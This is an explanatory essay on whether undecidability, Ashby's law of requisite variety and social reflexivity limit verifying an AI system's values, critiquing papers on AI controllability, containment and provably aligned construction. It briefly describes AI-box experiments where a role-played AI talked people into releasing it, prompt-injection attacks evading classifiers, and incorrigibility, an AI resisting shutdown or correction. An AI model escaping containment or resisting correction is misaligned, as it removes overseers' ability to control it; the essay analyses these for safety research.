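# Are undecidability, requisite variety and social reflexivity one limit on verifying AI values?

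## What is the combined thesis, and who argues for it?

Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. For artificial intelligence, one much-discussed requirement is that a system's values, meaning the goals and priorities that steer what it does, agree with what people want from it. An engineer could look for a general algorithm that gives a correct verdict on any AI system, try to prove something about one particular system, or gather empirical evidence by testing it. A number of writers hold that some or all of these tasks are impossible, and support this with theorems from logic, computer science and cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations).

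The combined thesis is that undecidability, requisite variety and social reflexivity express one limit, and that nobody can therefore verify an AI system's values. This full version is partly a reconstruction. Most published texts combine only two of the three ideas, and a search of the AI safety literature found none that argues from all three to this conclusion. The search did not cover economics or management cybernetics.

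### The three results

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936: no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to semantic properties, which concern what a program computes rather than how its code is written. Every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over the class of all programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but safety concerns what the machine does, so the theorem applies to it.

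According to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can, under stated conditions, reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety allows. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions something has. Suppose ten different disturbances can hit a system, and using the same response to any two of them always produces two different outcomes. A regulator with only five responses must use at least one response for more than one disturbance, so it cannot produce the same outcome for all ten.

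Social reflexivity is the two-way influence between what people believe or predict about a social system and how that system behaves. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money, while a forecast of heavy traffic can prevent the traffic by keeping drivers off the road. Unlike undecidability and requisite variety, social reflexivity is mainly an observation about societies, though economists have proved theorems about special cases.

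### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. To verify an AI system's values is to establish that its behaviour will satisfy human values in every situation it could meet.
2. Satisfying human values is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so no general algorithm can decide it for all programs.
3. Whoever checks or oversees a system needs at least as much variety as the system has, and people have less than an advanced AI.
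4. Human values are not a fixed standard, because AI systems, and people's verdicts on them, change the society that holds those values.
5. Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe one limit: no observer can fully capture a system that is as rich as the observer or that contains the observer.
6. Therefore nobody can verify an AI system's values.

Only parts of this argument are theorems. Premise 2 is Rice's theorem plus the assumption that someone can define "satisfying human values" as a property of what a program computes. Premise 3 applies a law about regulators, which act on outcomes, to people who only check. Premise 4 is an empirical claim. These additions are bridging premises, claims that connect a result about one kind of object to a conclusion about another.

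The argument depends most on premise 5. Without it, a critic can deal with the obstacles separately by restricting the class of programs, giving the overseers better tools, and writing the requirement down on a fixed date. Premise 5 lets a defender reply that every such escape brings the same difficulty back somewhere else. Gumbau Mezquita defends this kind of claim, though only for computability. He describes "a single structural obstruction" that returns when an AI modifies itself, when a second AI supervises the first, and when limited tests replace exact certification. But he also allows that someone can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, so even this well-developed claim of unity does not establish the conclusion in line 6 for a system that doesn't change.

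### What an impossibility theorem establishes

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of several dozen such results, defines an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem, as described in the claim, has no solution. Such a theorem follows from particular definitions and assumptions. If those change, the proof no longer applies, and the new problem may or may not be solvable.

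The survey covers the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. This result depends on the assumption of a uniform average. Some algorithms do beat others on problems with more structure, so the theorems don't prove that all learning methods are equally good.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial alignment function, where alignment means that an AI acts as people intend. The paper also argues that there is an enumerable set of AIs with proven alignment, which designers can construct from a finite set of operations already proven aligned. The two claims are compatible because the first is about every possible model and the second is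 only about models built in a particular way.

### Yampolskiy's case from many disciplines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has brought together the broadest collection of such results in a single argument. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humanity can't remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, at least not fully. He concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He says he is seeking impossibility in the sense of a mathematical proof conditional on specified axioms, rather than in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that," a distinction he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk.

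Yampolskiy's own proof concerns what he calls explicit control, where the AI carries out commands nearly literally. If such an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Yampolskiy models this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic (and whose axioms an algorithm can list) has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. The paradox is sound for this kind of control, but it applies equally to a human employee, or to a person giving orders to herself. Brcic and Yampolskiy make this point in their survey, where they mark the result as proven only "under degenerate conditions". Since the argument rules out self-control as well as control over AI, its definition of control is probably too strict to be of much use.

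In most of the paper, Yampolskiy surveys thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy, largely through direct quotations. He argues by reduction. If solving the control problem requires solving a sub-problem that is known to be unsolvable, then the control problem is unsolvable too. This argument is valid if the sub-problem really is required.

In the pages on control theory, Yampolskiy draws on both of Ashby's main results, the law of requisite variety and the Good Regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970. He quotes a strong form of the theorem, in which a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" has to share the structure of whatever it regulates (be "isomorphic" to it). He adds Ashby's remark that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfectly efficient, because it gets information about disturbances only through the error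 it suppresses, so the better it works, the less information it gets. From these results Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, since they cannot model one and Ashby showed that a model is necessary.

That last step is weak. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves point out a year later that the Good Regulator theorem concerns optimal control, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a tutorial for AI researchers, also reports a dispute over whether Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper proves what its title claims, namely that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it.

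Yampolskiy treats Rice's theorem more carefully. He concedes the standard objection that designers do not face an arbitrary AI "as if gifted to us by aliens" and can build one with the properties they want. But he estimates that about 1% of researchers care about safety, because a large machine learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if those researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates a chance of around 91% that someone else will build the first general AI, which will then in effect be arbitrary. This argument does not bear on the theorem, in which "arbitrary" means that one algorithm has to handle every program. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a single program, even one whose developers ignored safety.

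Yampolskiy hardly discusses social reflexivity. Under economics, he cites a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone, and he suggests that anticipating human wants may be harder still. Elsewhere he predicts that people will end up adjusting to a superintelligence's values instead of the reverse. This comes close to premise 4, but he cites no theorem to support it.

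Yampolskiy's strategy also differs from the combined thesis in that he presents his results as separate lines of evidence and remarks that "just one argument would suffice". If the results are separate, a critic who defeats one leaves the others intact, whereas if they are a single limit, a flaw in the account of that limit damages them all. One argument suffices only if it reaches the conclusion by itself, and several arguments that each fall short of a proof do not add up to one.

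Yampolskiy's conclusion is about certainty. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version, he again claims that advanced AI cannot be "fully" controlled. To draw a practical verdict from this, he needs a further premise, and the 2020 paper states it openly: where extinction is possible, anything less than 100% safety is not enough. That premise is a judgement about acceptable risk. The 2021 survey, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, is milder. It holds that deductive limits exclude perfect guarantees but that probabilistic ones are attainable, and it leaves open how much probability is enough.

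### Narrower combinations

The argument also circulates in much shorter form on discussion forums. One post lists Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem in a single sentence as "foundational mathematical laws", and concludes that absolute, provable safety for general-purpose AI is a "computational impossibility". It also claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee, but the Conant–Ashby theorem is about optimal regulators, and the post gives no support for extending it to checks. On undecidability, the post cites the later journal version of the work by Melo and colleagues, according to whose title machines that halt resolve the undecidability of alignment. The post also recommends "formally verifiable subsystems", so its author evidently does not think all verification is hopeless. It does not discuss social reflexivity.

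Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues against "complete control", which she defines as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She gives five constraints:

- Incompleteness, for which she reuses the "Disobey" paradox.
- Indeterminacy: facts alone do not settle what one ought to do, and no finite code of rules seems to capture morality.
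- Incorrigibility, the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or correction when these get in the way of its goal.
- Unverifiability, which she bases on Löb's theorem, informally the result that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI that acts only on proof would therefore have trouble certifying a more powerful successor.
- Incomputability, which rests on a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that an algorithm for detecting harmful behaviour in any program would also solve Turing's halting problem.

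Haider's list of constraints includes neither Ashby's law nor social feedback. It also mixes different kinds of claim. Indeterminacy is a position in moral philosophy, while the evidence for incorrigibility comes from models of particular kinds of agent, so when Haider writes that the constraints "collectively prove" impossibility, she is using "prove" in more than one sense. Her advice is still modest. She recommends giving up on perfect containment and accepting methods with a small error rate.

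An older argument from cybernetics also combines requisite variety with a limit on computation. In *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Fischer reviews the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville's claim that strict control of even modest systems exceeds the computational limits of the planet. This limit is on how much computing matter can do. It differs from undecidability, because an undecidable problem would stay undecidable on a computer with unlimited time and memory.

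The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy comes closest to joining all three. It includes Rice's theorem, the law of requisite variety, and a strict form of social reflexivity, the result that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose participants know the forecasting program. It also proposes a common root, "capacity disparity", meaning that each result involves objects of different size. But Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the three results under three different mechanisms (deduction, indistinguishability and induction), and they derive the unverifiability of AI from Rice's theorem alone. The disparities also differ in kind. One is between countable and uncountable infinities, another is between the numbers of states of two mechanisms, and the third is between finite experience and the many hypotheses that fit it. The shared label therefore suggests premise 5 but does not prove it.

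### The objection

The main objection to the combined thesis is that its argument equivocates, using the same word in two senses, so the premises do not jointly support the conclusion. The argument may do this with four words.

"System" means something different in each argument. In Rice's theorem it is a program, and the theorem covers all programs at once. In Ashby's law it is an arrangement of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and in social reflexivity it is a society that includes the person making the forecast. "Model" also has more than one meaning. For Conant and Ashby it is a mapping between the states of a system and the actions of its regulator, whereas a social forecast is a model that people can read and react to. Williams, writing about the Good Regulator theorem on the forum LessWrong, argues that attempts to apply it to alignment depend on what counts as the system and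 what counts as a model of it, and that writers often state neither. "Reflexivity" varies too. In *Problems with Abstract Observers*, a paper on cybernetics, a regulator achieves it by keeping a second model, of itself, and no society is involved.

The meaning of "verification" matters most because the term appears in the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for verifying program behavior. Ashby's law limits how tightly a regulator can control outcomes, which is a different problem from verification. Social reflexivity threatens the empirical evidence for a claim about people, because the claim may change what it describes. If these are three different failures, someone could accept all three results and still prove that a particular AI system meets a particular written requirement.

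## What does undecidability show about checking an AI system?

Undecidability is a fact about programs, so applying it to AI means treating an AI system as a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the usual justification. An AI system is a physical device, and as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory, cannot. Fox presents this as a hypothesis because nobody can prove it mathematically.

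Under that hypothesis, a "system" is a program, a "model" is the mathematical function the program computes, and "verification" means running an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. The function gives an output for each input, or no output if the program runs forever.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Turing's halting theorem has a short proof. Suppose there is a program H that takes the code of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. We can then write another program, D, that takes the code of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop if given its own code as input. D loops forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever.

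Suppose we run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have reported that D runs forever. If D runs forever, H must have reported that D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

Rice's theorem is proved by reduction, which means showing that an algorithm for one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. For example, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain forbidden message. For any program p and input x, we could write a wrapper that runs p on x, suppresses its output, and prints the forbidden message if p stops. The wrapper prints the message exactly when p stops on x, so the checker could be used to decide whether p stops on x, which no algorithm can do for every p and x.

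The same argument works for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, and Gumbau Mezquita's proof of this general version is correct. The proof starts with a program that runs forever on every input. Some program q must differ from it in whether it has the property. The wrapper now runs p on x and, if that run ends, behaves like q. If p stops on x, the wrapper computes the same function as q. Otherwise it computes nothing, like the endless program. A checker for the property would therefore again decide whether p stops on x.

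Melo and colleagues give nearly the same proof but omit the choice of q. Their wrapper is supposed to compute some function without the property when p never stops, but it can't, because it is still waiting for p to stop. Choosing q as above fixes this.

### Gödel's theorem is about one theory

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns proofs in a single formal theory, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. For each theory that meets the theorem's conditions, Gödel constructed a sentence G that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Within the theory, G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof there. If the theory proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, and would contradict itself. If it refuted G, it would prove that G has a proof although none exists. To rule out this second case, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley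 Rosser later used a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm can answer all of them correctly. Incompleteness instead concerns a single sentence, G, that a particular theory can't prove. Adding G as an axiom produces a theory that proves it, but the larger theory has another sentence it can't prove.

The two theorems are connected. If a theory proves only true statements about programs, we can try to find out whether a program p stops by running p while searching through all the theory's proofs for one showing that p never stops. If every program that runs forever had such a proof, this procedure would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. So at least one program runs forever although the theory can't prove that it does.

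One such program searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and prints the forbidden message if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never prints the message, but ZFC can't prove this, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent theory like ZFC can't prove its own consistency. So people go too far when they answer the undecidability argument by claiming that every individual program has a proof of safety or a proof of danger, at least if they mean proofs in one theory chosen in advance. The example is artificial, though, and a stronger theory does prove the program safe.

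### Every program and this program

Suppose a heater's power must never exceed 100 units. Its controller reads the temperature and passes it to a procedure that suggests a power level. The controller's last line returns the suggestion if it is a number between 0 and 100, and returns 0 otherwise. Reading that line is enough to prove that the power setting never exceeds 100. The proof holds even if the procedure is a neural network that nobody understands, or if it runs forever, in which case the controller returns nothing.

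"Never returns a number above 100" is still a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Even so, it can be proved for this program in one line.

Rice's theorem does not imply that a certain AI system is beyond verification, because the two claims order their quantifiers differently. The theorem has the form "for every checker, there is a program on which it fails", while the claim about the system has the form "there is a program on which every checker fails". Similarly, every lock can have a key without one key opening every lock. Fox makes the same point with an example from complexity theory. Rice's theorem applies to the property of having solutions that a computer can check quickly, but computer scientists have proved that many particular problems have this property.

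The claim as stated is false for a single program, because one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe", gives the right verdict on it. This isn't verification, since we may not know which algorithm is right. But it shows that undecidability has no meaning for a single yes-or-no question. Calling one system unverifiable requires a different notion, such as the absence of a proof in a given theory.

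Rice's theorem also allows a general checker that declares a program safe only if it finds a proof, and otherwise returns "unknown". It never certifies an unsafe program, but it fails to certify some safe ones. That can be good enough for developers, who choose which programs to build and can rewrite one that the checker doesn't certify.

### Applying the theorems to AI

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reduction to superintelligence, in the proof about harmful behaviour that Haider cites. They assumed a sufficiently precise definition of harm to humans, and they extended the result to containment, the task of keeping an AI from doing damage. Their result is correct for arbitrary programs, given that they define harm in terms of outputs.

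Fox objects to the definition. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which two programs that compute the same function must either both have or both lack. Many things people want from a machine also depend on how it computes. Fox imagines a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then computes exactly what some harmless machine computes. An observer who watches the tape learns the secret, so only the harmless machine is contained. Speed also matters. If an autonomous bus has less than a second to choose a course, a program that reaches the best decision an hour later is not a moral driver. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an algorithm can decide if a machine is contained, moral or intelligent, and that these questions remain open.

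Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this avoids undecidability in fewer cases than it seems to, because one can often repeat the reduction without it. If a definition of containment allows a machine to spend some of its time simulating another program, one can build a machine that simulates a program p on input x for as many steps as the machine's own input is long. If p has stopped by then, the machine releases the secret. Otherwise, it gives a harmless answer. This machine responds quickly to every input, and it is contained if and only if p never stops on x. Therefore, no algorithm can decide containment in this sense for all machines, even if all of them are fast.

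Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, and cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI in a chat window, talked people into letting him out in three of five attempts. The experiments are evidence that containment can fail, but they don't bear on whether an algorithm could recognise which machines will escape.

The boldest application comes from Hector Zenil's group at King's College London. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues claim to prove that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". The proof, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, describes an agent that simulates a Turing machine M on an input x. The agent's outputs settle on a constant value if M stops and keep changing if M never stops.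 An algorithm that could tell whether such an agent's outputs will settle would therefore solve the halting problem. This part of the argument is sound, but the text then extends the result to "any LLM (large language model) AI agent", which is the quantifier mistake. The agents in the proof were built to simulate M, so the proof gives no information about agents built for other purposes.

Their result is also about whether an agent settles on an answer, which is different from whether it is safe. An agent can settle on a harmful answer, or alternate forever between two harmless ones. The heater controller keeps the output of an unpredictable procedure within limits without predicting it. This counts against the supplement's further inference that nobody can steer an AI system "for exactly the same reason" that nobody can predict it.

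The group's 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argues instead from Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently general AI will run into true statements its formal framework can't prove and will have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may make it unpredictable. The preprint doesn't show how unprovability leads to unpredictability. For example, a system that refuses to act whenever it has found no proof within one second is easy to predict in this respect, however many unprovable statements it meets.

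The PNAS Nexus paper also reports experiments in which language models held ten ethical debates and produced 1,029 comments. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ended each debate after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes. The experiments don't support the theorem, because every debate was certain to stop, though they may show something about how easily models change their opinions.

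### Building systems that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues draw a constructive lesson from the same theorems. They assume a judge, a program that reports whether an output is acceptable for a given input. To show why no verifier works for every AI, they describe an adversary that contains copies of the verifier's code and its own code. The adversary runs the verifier on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned".

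The adversary is no obstacle for designers who build only from parts already proven aligned, because each system they build comes with a proof of alignment. Melo and colleagues' simplest method is a filter. The system runs the judge on each output and, if the judge rejects it, releases a fixed acceptable output instead. The last line of the heater controller is an example of this filter.

The filter is more powerful than the paper suggests. If a program never produces an unacceptable output, adding the filter changes none of its outputs, because the judge never rejects any, and the combined program is provably safe. This holds even if nobody has found a proof that the original program is safe. So for requirements that only forbid bad outputs, every safe program has a provably safe counterpart that behaves the same way but takes longer to run. The same is not true of a requirement that the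 system must always answer eventually. A diagonal argument shows that no algorithmic list of programs that always answer can include a program for every such behaviour.

Melo and colleagues do acknowledge some drawbacks. The substitute output may be useless, and writing the judge is the hard part. Someone could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned system. The guarantee can also fail when engineers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, because the loop may never end and the judge only assesses single outputs. To fix this, they propose a counter that forces the agent into one of a small number of final states after a fixed number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine one by one.

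They go on to claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This follows only if the length of the input is also limited. The machine that simulates p for a number of steps equal to the length of its input always halts. But no algorithm can tell for every p whether the machine will ever release the secret, because it may do so only on some enormously long input.

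### Finite systems

Undecidability does not apply to a program that always halts and has bounded inputs, because one can run it on every possible input and check the results. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle something like this is possible for all of them.

Checking every input is infeasible in practice. An input of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4699 forms, or roughly 2^15,610, whereas Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 as a number of steps that one might still call tractable. They infer that establishing a property of any finite computer requires a much bigger computer, then a still bigger one to check that one, and so on without end. That describes exhaustive search, but the one-line proof about the heater controller covers all inputs, and one can follow it without a larger controller.

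For finite systems, then, the question is how much computation a proof takes, and complexity theory partly answers it. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a basic verification problem for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given forbidden range, is NP-complete. Each unit in these networks passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy, but n units can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time on the hardest cases, although nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

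For certain transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) found verification to be EXPSPACE-complete. This means the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a related result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs. Agarwal shows that this problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation.

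These are worst-case results about families of networks, so the quantifier objection applies to them too. They rule out a checker that is fast on every network in the family (assuming P ≠ NP, in the NP cases). A particular network can still be easy to check, for instance because its last layer limits the output to a fixed range. But the results do undermine the hope that finiteness makes verification routine.

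Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that even restricting the problem to finite systems does not avoid undecidability. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", applied to individual objects. The proof represents a program's run as a finite grid, in which each row records the contents of the memory at one moment. A first-order sentence states that the grid follows the program's rules and ends in a halt, and such a grid exists exactly if the program halts. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations.

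The theorem is correct, and again it rules out a single algorithm that decides every sentence. A person can still prove a particular sentence for hardware of every size, as with the heater controller, whose last line works the same on any machine. An actual system also runs on one configuration, and he grants that exhaustive search would in principle succeed on that configuration.

He adds that verification can be hard even in a single fixed environment, because the problem is PSPACE-hard, and he claims that for some specifications no method faster than exponential exists if P ≠ PSPACE. That claim does not follow, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out polynomial-time methods but not methods whose running time grows at a rate between polynomial and exponential.

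### Systems that modify themselves

The objection may seem not to apply to an AI that rewrites its own code, because a proof about its current version may not hold for the next one. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe, rather than one of each. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

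The proof applies only if the successor's behaviour depends on what the original program computes, not on how its code is written. This is a strange condition for self-modification, because two programs with the same behaviour but different code could easily rewrite themselves in different ways.

Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers from this theorem that no algorithm can tell whether a program that is safe now will be safe after the next step. His own example is a counterexample. He counts a program as safe if it gives an output for every input, and his rule turns each program into one that gives an output for no input except possibly 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidability in the example comes entirely from asking whether the present program is safe, which the inference assumes we already know.

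Part of his claim holds in a different example. Suppose programs reply to numbered requests, and call a program safe if it replies harmlessly to request 0. Suppose also that the rule makes the new version reply to each request as the old version would have replied to the next one. For any program p and input x, one can write a program that replies harmlessly to request 0 but, on request 1, runs p on x and replies harmlessly only after p stops. This program is safe, and its successor is safe exactly if p stops on x. So under this rule, no algorithm can tell for every safe program whether its successor will be safe.

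The repaired claim is again about every program. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The shift is a counterexample to this too. Take a program that replies to each request with the request's number. After one shift it replies with the next number, and after two shifts with the one after that. It never stops changing, and all its versions are provably harmless. He concedes elsewhere that his theorem may no longer apply if designers restrict the permitted modifications, though this would limit self-improvement to some extent. In any case, the initial code and the rule for changing it together make up one program, and a proof about that program can cover all its later versions.

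He also argues that a system that checks a general AI must itself be a general AI, and hence equally uncertifiable, because a weaker checker observes the AI's behaviour only on a limited set of inputs and violations can occur outside it. But a checker can also read code and proofs. In proof-carrying code, which he discusses himself, the AI has to supply a proof with each action, and a small, fast program checks the proof. The checker can be far simpler than the AI, though the AI can no longer take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

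The argument is much better when applied to testing. Suppose testers try inputs 0 to t on version t, which is correct on exactly those inputs and fails on all larger ones. Every version gets a perfect score but fails on the next input. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a program can pass any finite number of tests and still fail elsewhere, but does not suggest that this example would happen by accident. The result is a limit on empirical evidence and holds for decidable programs as much as for undecidable ones.

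### One program in an open-ended environment

A defender of the undecidability argument can accept the quantifier objection and still reply that it addresses the wrong question. People who worry about an AI system want to know what one particular program will do in every situation it may encounter, so "every" ranges over situations rather than programs.

A theorem supports this reply. A universal machine is a single program that can run any other program given to it as input. Since its possible inputs include every program, no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether this fixed machine will stop. An AI agent that writes and executes code, or that follows instructions it finds in documents, is similar. If its memory were unlimited and it could run anything, no algorithm could sort all the situations it might face into those where it does harm and those where it doesn't. The system is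 fixed throughout, so the objection about arbitrary programs does not apply.

Still, whether the agent is safe in every situation is a single question. It is easy to answer for a completely unrestricted agent, which is unsafe because some input will make it run a harmful program. To show that an agent is safe, designers have to restrict what it can do until one proof covers every situation, and undecidability doesn't prevent them from finding such a restriction.

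Undecidability does affect how much the restriction reduces the agent's usefulness. When the output is a power level, the judge only has to compare two numbers. When the output is code, the judge has to work out what that code would do. Rice's theorem then applies, so the judge will sometimes block harmless code or let harmful code pass. A judge that passes only what it can prove harmless preserves the guarantee but makes the agent less useful, and this loss is likely to grow as the agent's work becomes more varied.

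A similar problem arises in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. They found that classifiers for such attacks perform near chance when the attack manipulates the context, and they argue that fixed policies either admit these attacks or block legitimate requests. This is evidence about current classifiers and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The alignment paper says that the computational results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

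The open-ended environment also creates a difficulty that has little to do with computation. A proof that an agent's outputs lead to no harm needs premises about what happens in the world after each output, and these premises come from observation. If they are wrong or incomplete, the agent can still do damage even if the proof is flawless. For example, a controller that is just a table of ten entries, each opening a certain valve, is as decidable as a program can be, but checking the table doesn't show whether the valves connect to the right pipes.

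## What does the law of requisite variety show about controlling an AI system?

The effect of a controller's output depends on what else is acting on the world. A gust of wind or an odd request from a customer can change the result of an output that was harmless yesterday. Ashby's law limits how far a controller can even out the effects of such disturbances by choosing its responses to them.

### Ashby's table game

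Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derives the law from a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). They look at a table with a letter in every cell. D picks a row. R sees D's choice and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. R wants the same letter every time or, failing that, as few different letters as possible. Ashby illustrates the bound with a table of nine rows and three columns. The one below has the same size but different letters:

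| D's choice | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | g |
| 2 | e | a | h |
| 3 | f | i | a |
| 4 | b | e | d |
| 5 | g | b | e |
| 6 | h | f | b |
| 7 | c | g | f |
| 8 | d | c | i |
| 9 | i | h | c |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so with three columns R can get any one letter as the outcome for at most three rows. Since there are nine rows, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes remain, whatever R does. The same argument gives at least r/c outcomes for a table with r rows and c columns.

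In this table R can limit the outcomes to three by aiming for a in rows 1 to 3, b in rows 4 to 6 and c in rows 7 to 9. If all 27 cells contained different outcomes, R would be left with nine. Requisite variety is necessary for good regulation, but it isn't sufficient.

If we measure variety in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2, the division becomes a subtraction. Writing V_D, V_R and V_O for the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, we get

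V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Here V_D is about 3.17 bits and V_R about 1.58, so at least 1.58 bits of variety remain, which is three outcomes again.

Ashby also proves a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about something on average. H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the disturbance when we know the response. The rule against repeated letters becomes the condition H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome: when we know the response, we must be at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. Then

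H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The equality holds because both sides are the joint uncertainty about D and R. The first inequality is the condition, and the last step holds because knowing R can't make us more uncertain about E on average. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The expression in brackets measures how much information the response carries about the disturbance. A regulator that responds at random may have plenty of variety, but its responses carry no information about the disturbance, so it achieves nothing. If each disturbance determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the bound becomes H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as before.

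This version treats regulation as communication. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's crew can choose one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Under the law's conditions, the crew can cancel out at most that much disturbance per second.

The counting version of the law has four conditions:

- The table is fixed, and the row and column together determine the outcome.
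- R has exactly one response to each disturbance.
- Every disturbance occurs sooner or later.
- No outcome appears twice in the same column.

Ashby points out that none of this depends on the properties of machines. The theorem concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, and so "owes nothing to experiment". Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. This is hardly a criticism of the proof, since every theorem follows from its assumptions. Dewhurst's more important complaint is that people treat the law as an empirical truth and then overlook other ways to design a controller. Whether they overlook any depends mostly on the fourth condition.

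### When one response is enough

Suppose we add a fourth column, "block", to the table, with z in every row. R can then choose "block" every time and always get z, so all nine disturbances lead to one outcome even though R never varies its response.

Ashby allows for this. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound falls from r/c to r/(kc), or in bits to V_D − log k − V_R. With the new column, k is 9, so the bound is below one outcome and rules out nothing. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, likewise subtracts a term K for "buffering". Ashby's example of buffering is a tortoise's shell, which turns many kinds of bites and blows into the same negligible disturbance. He contrasts it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust with a suitable movement, which is the case the simple form of the law describes.

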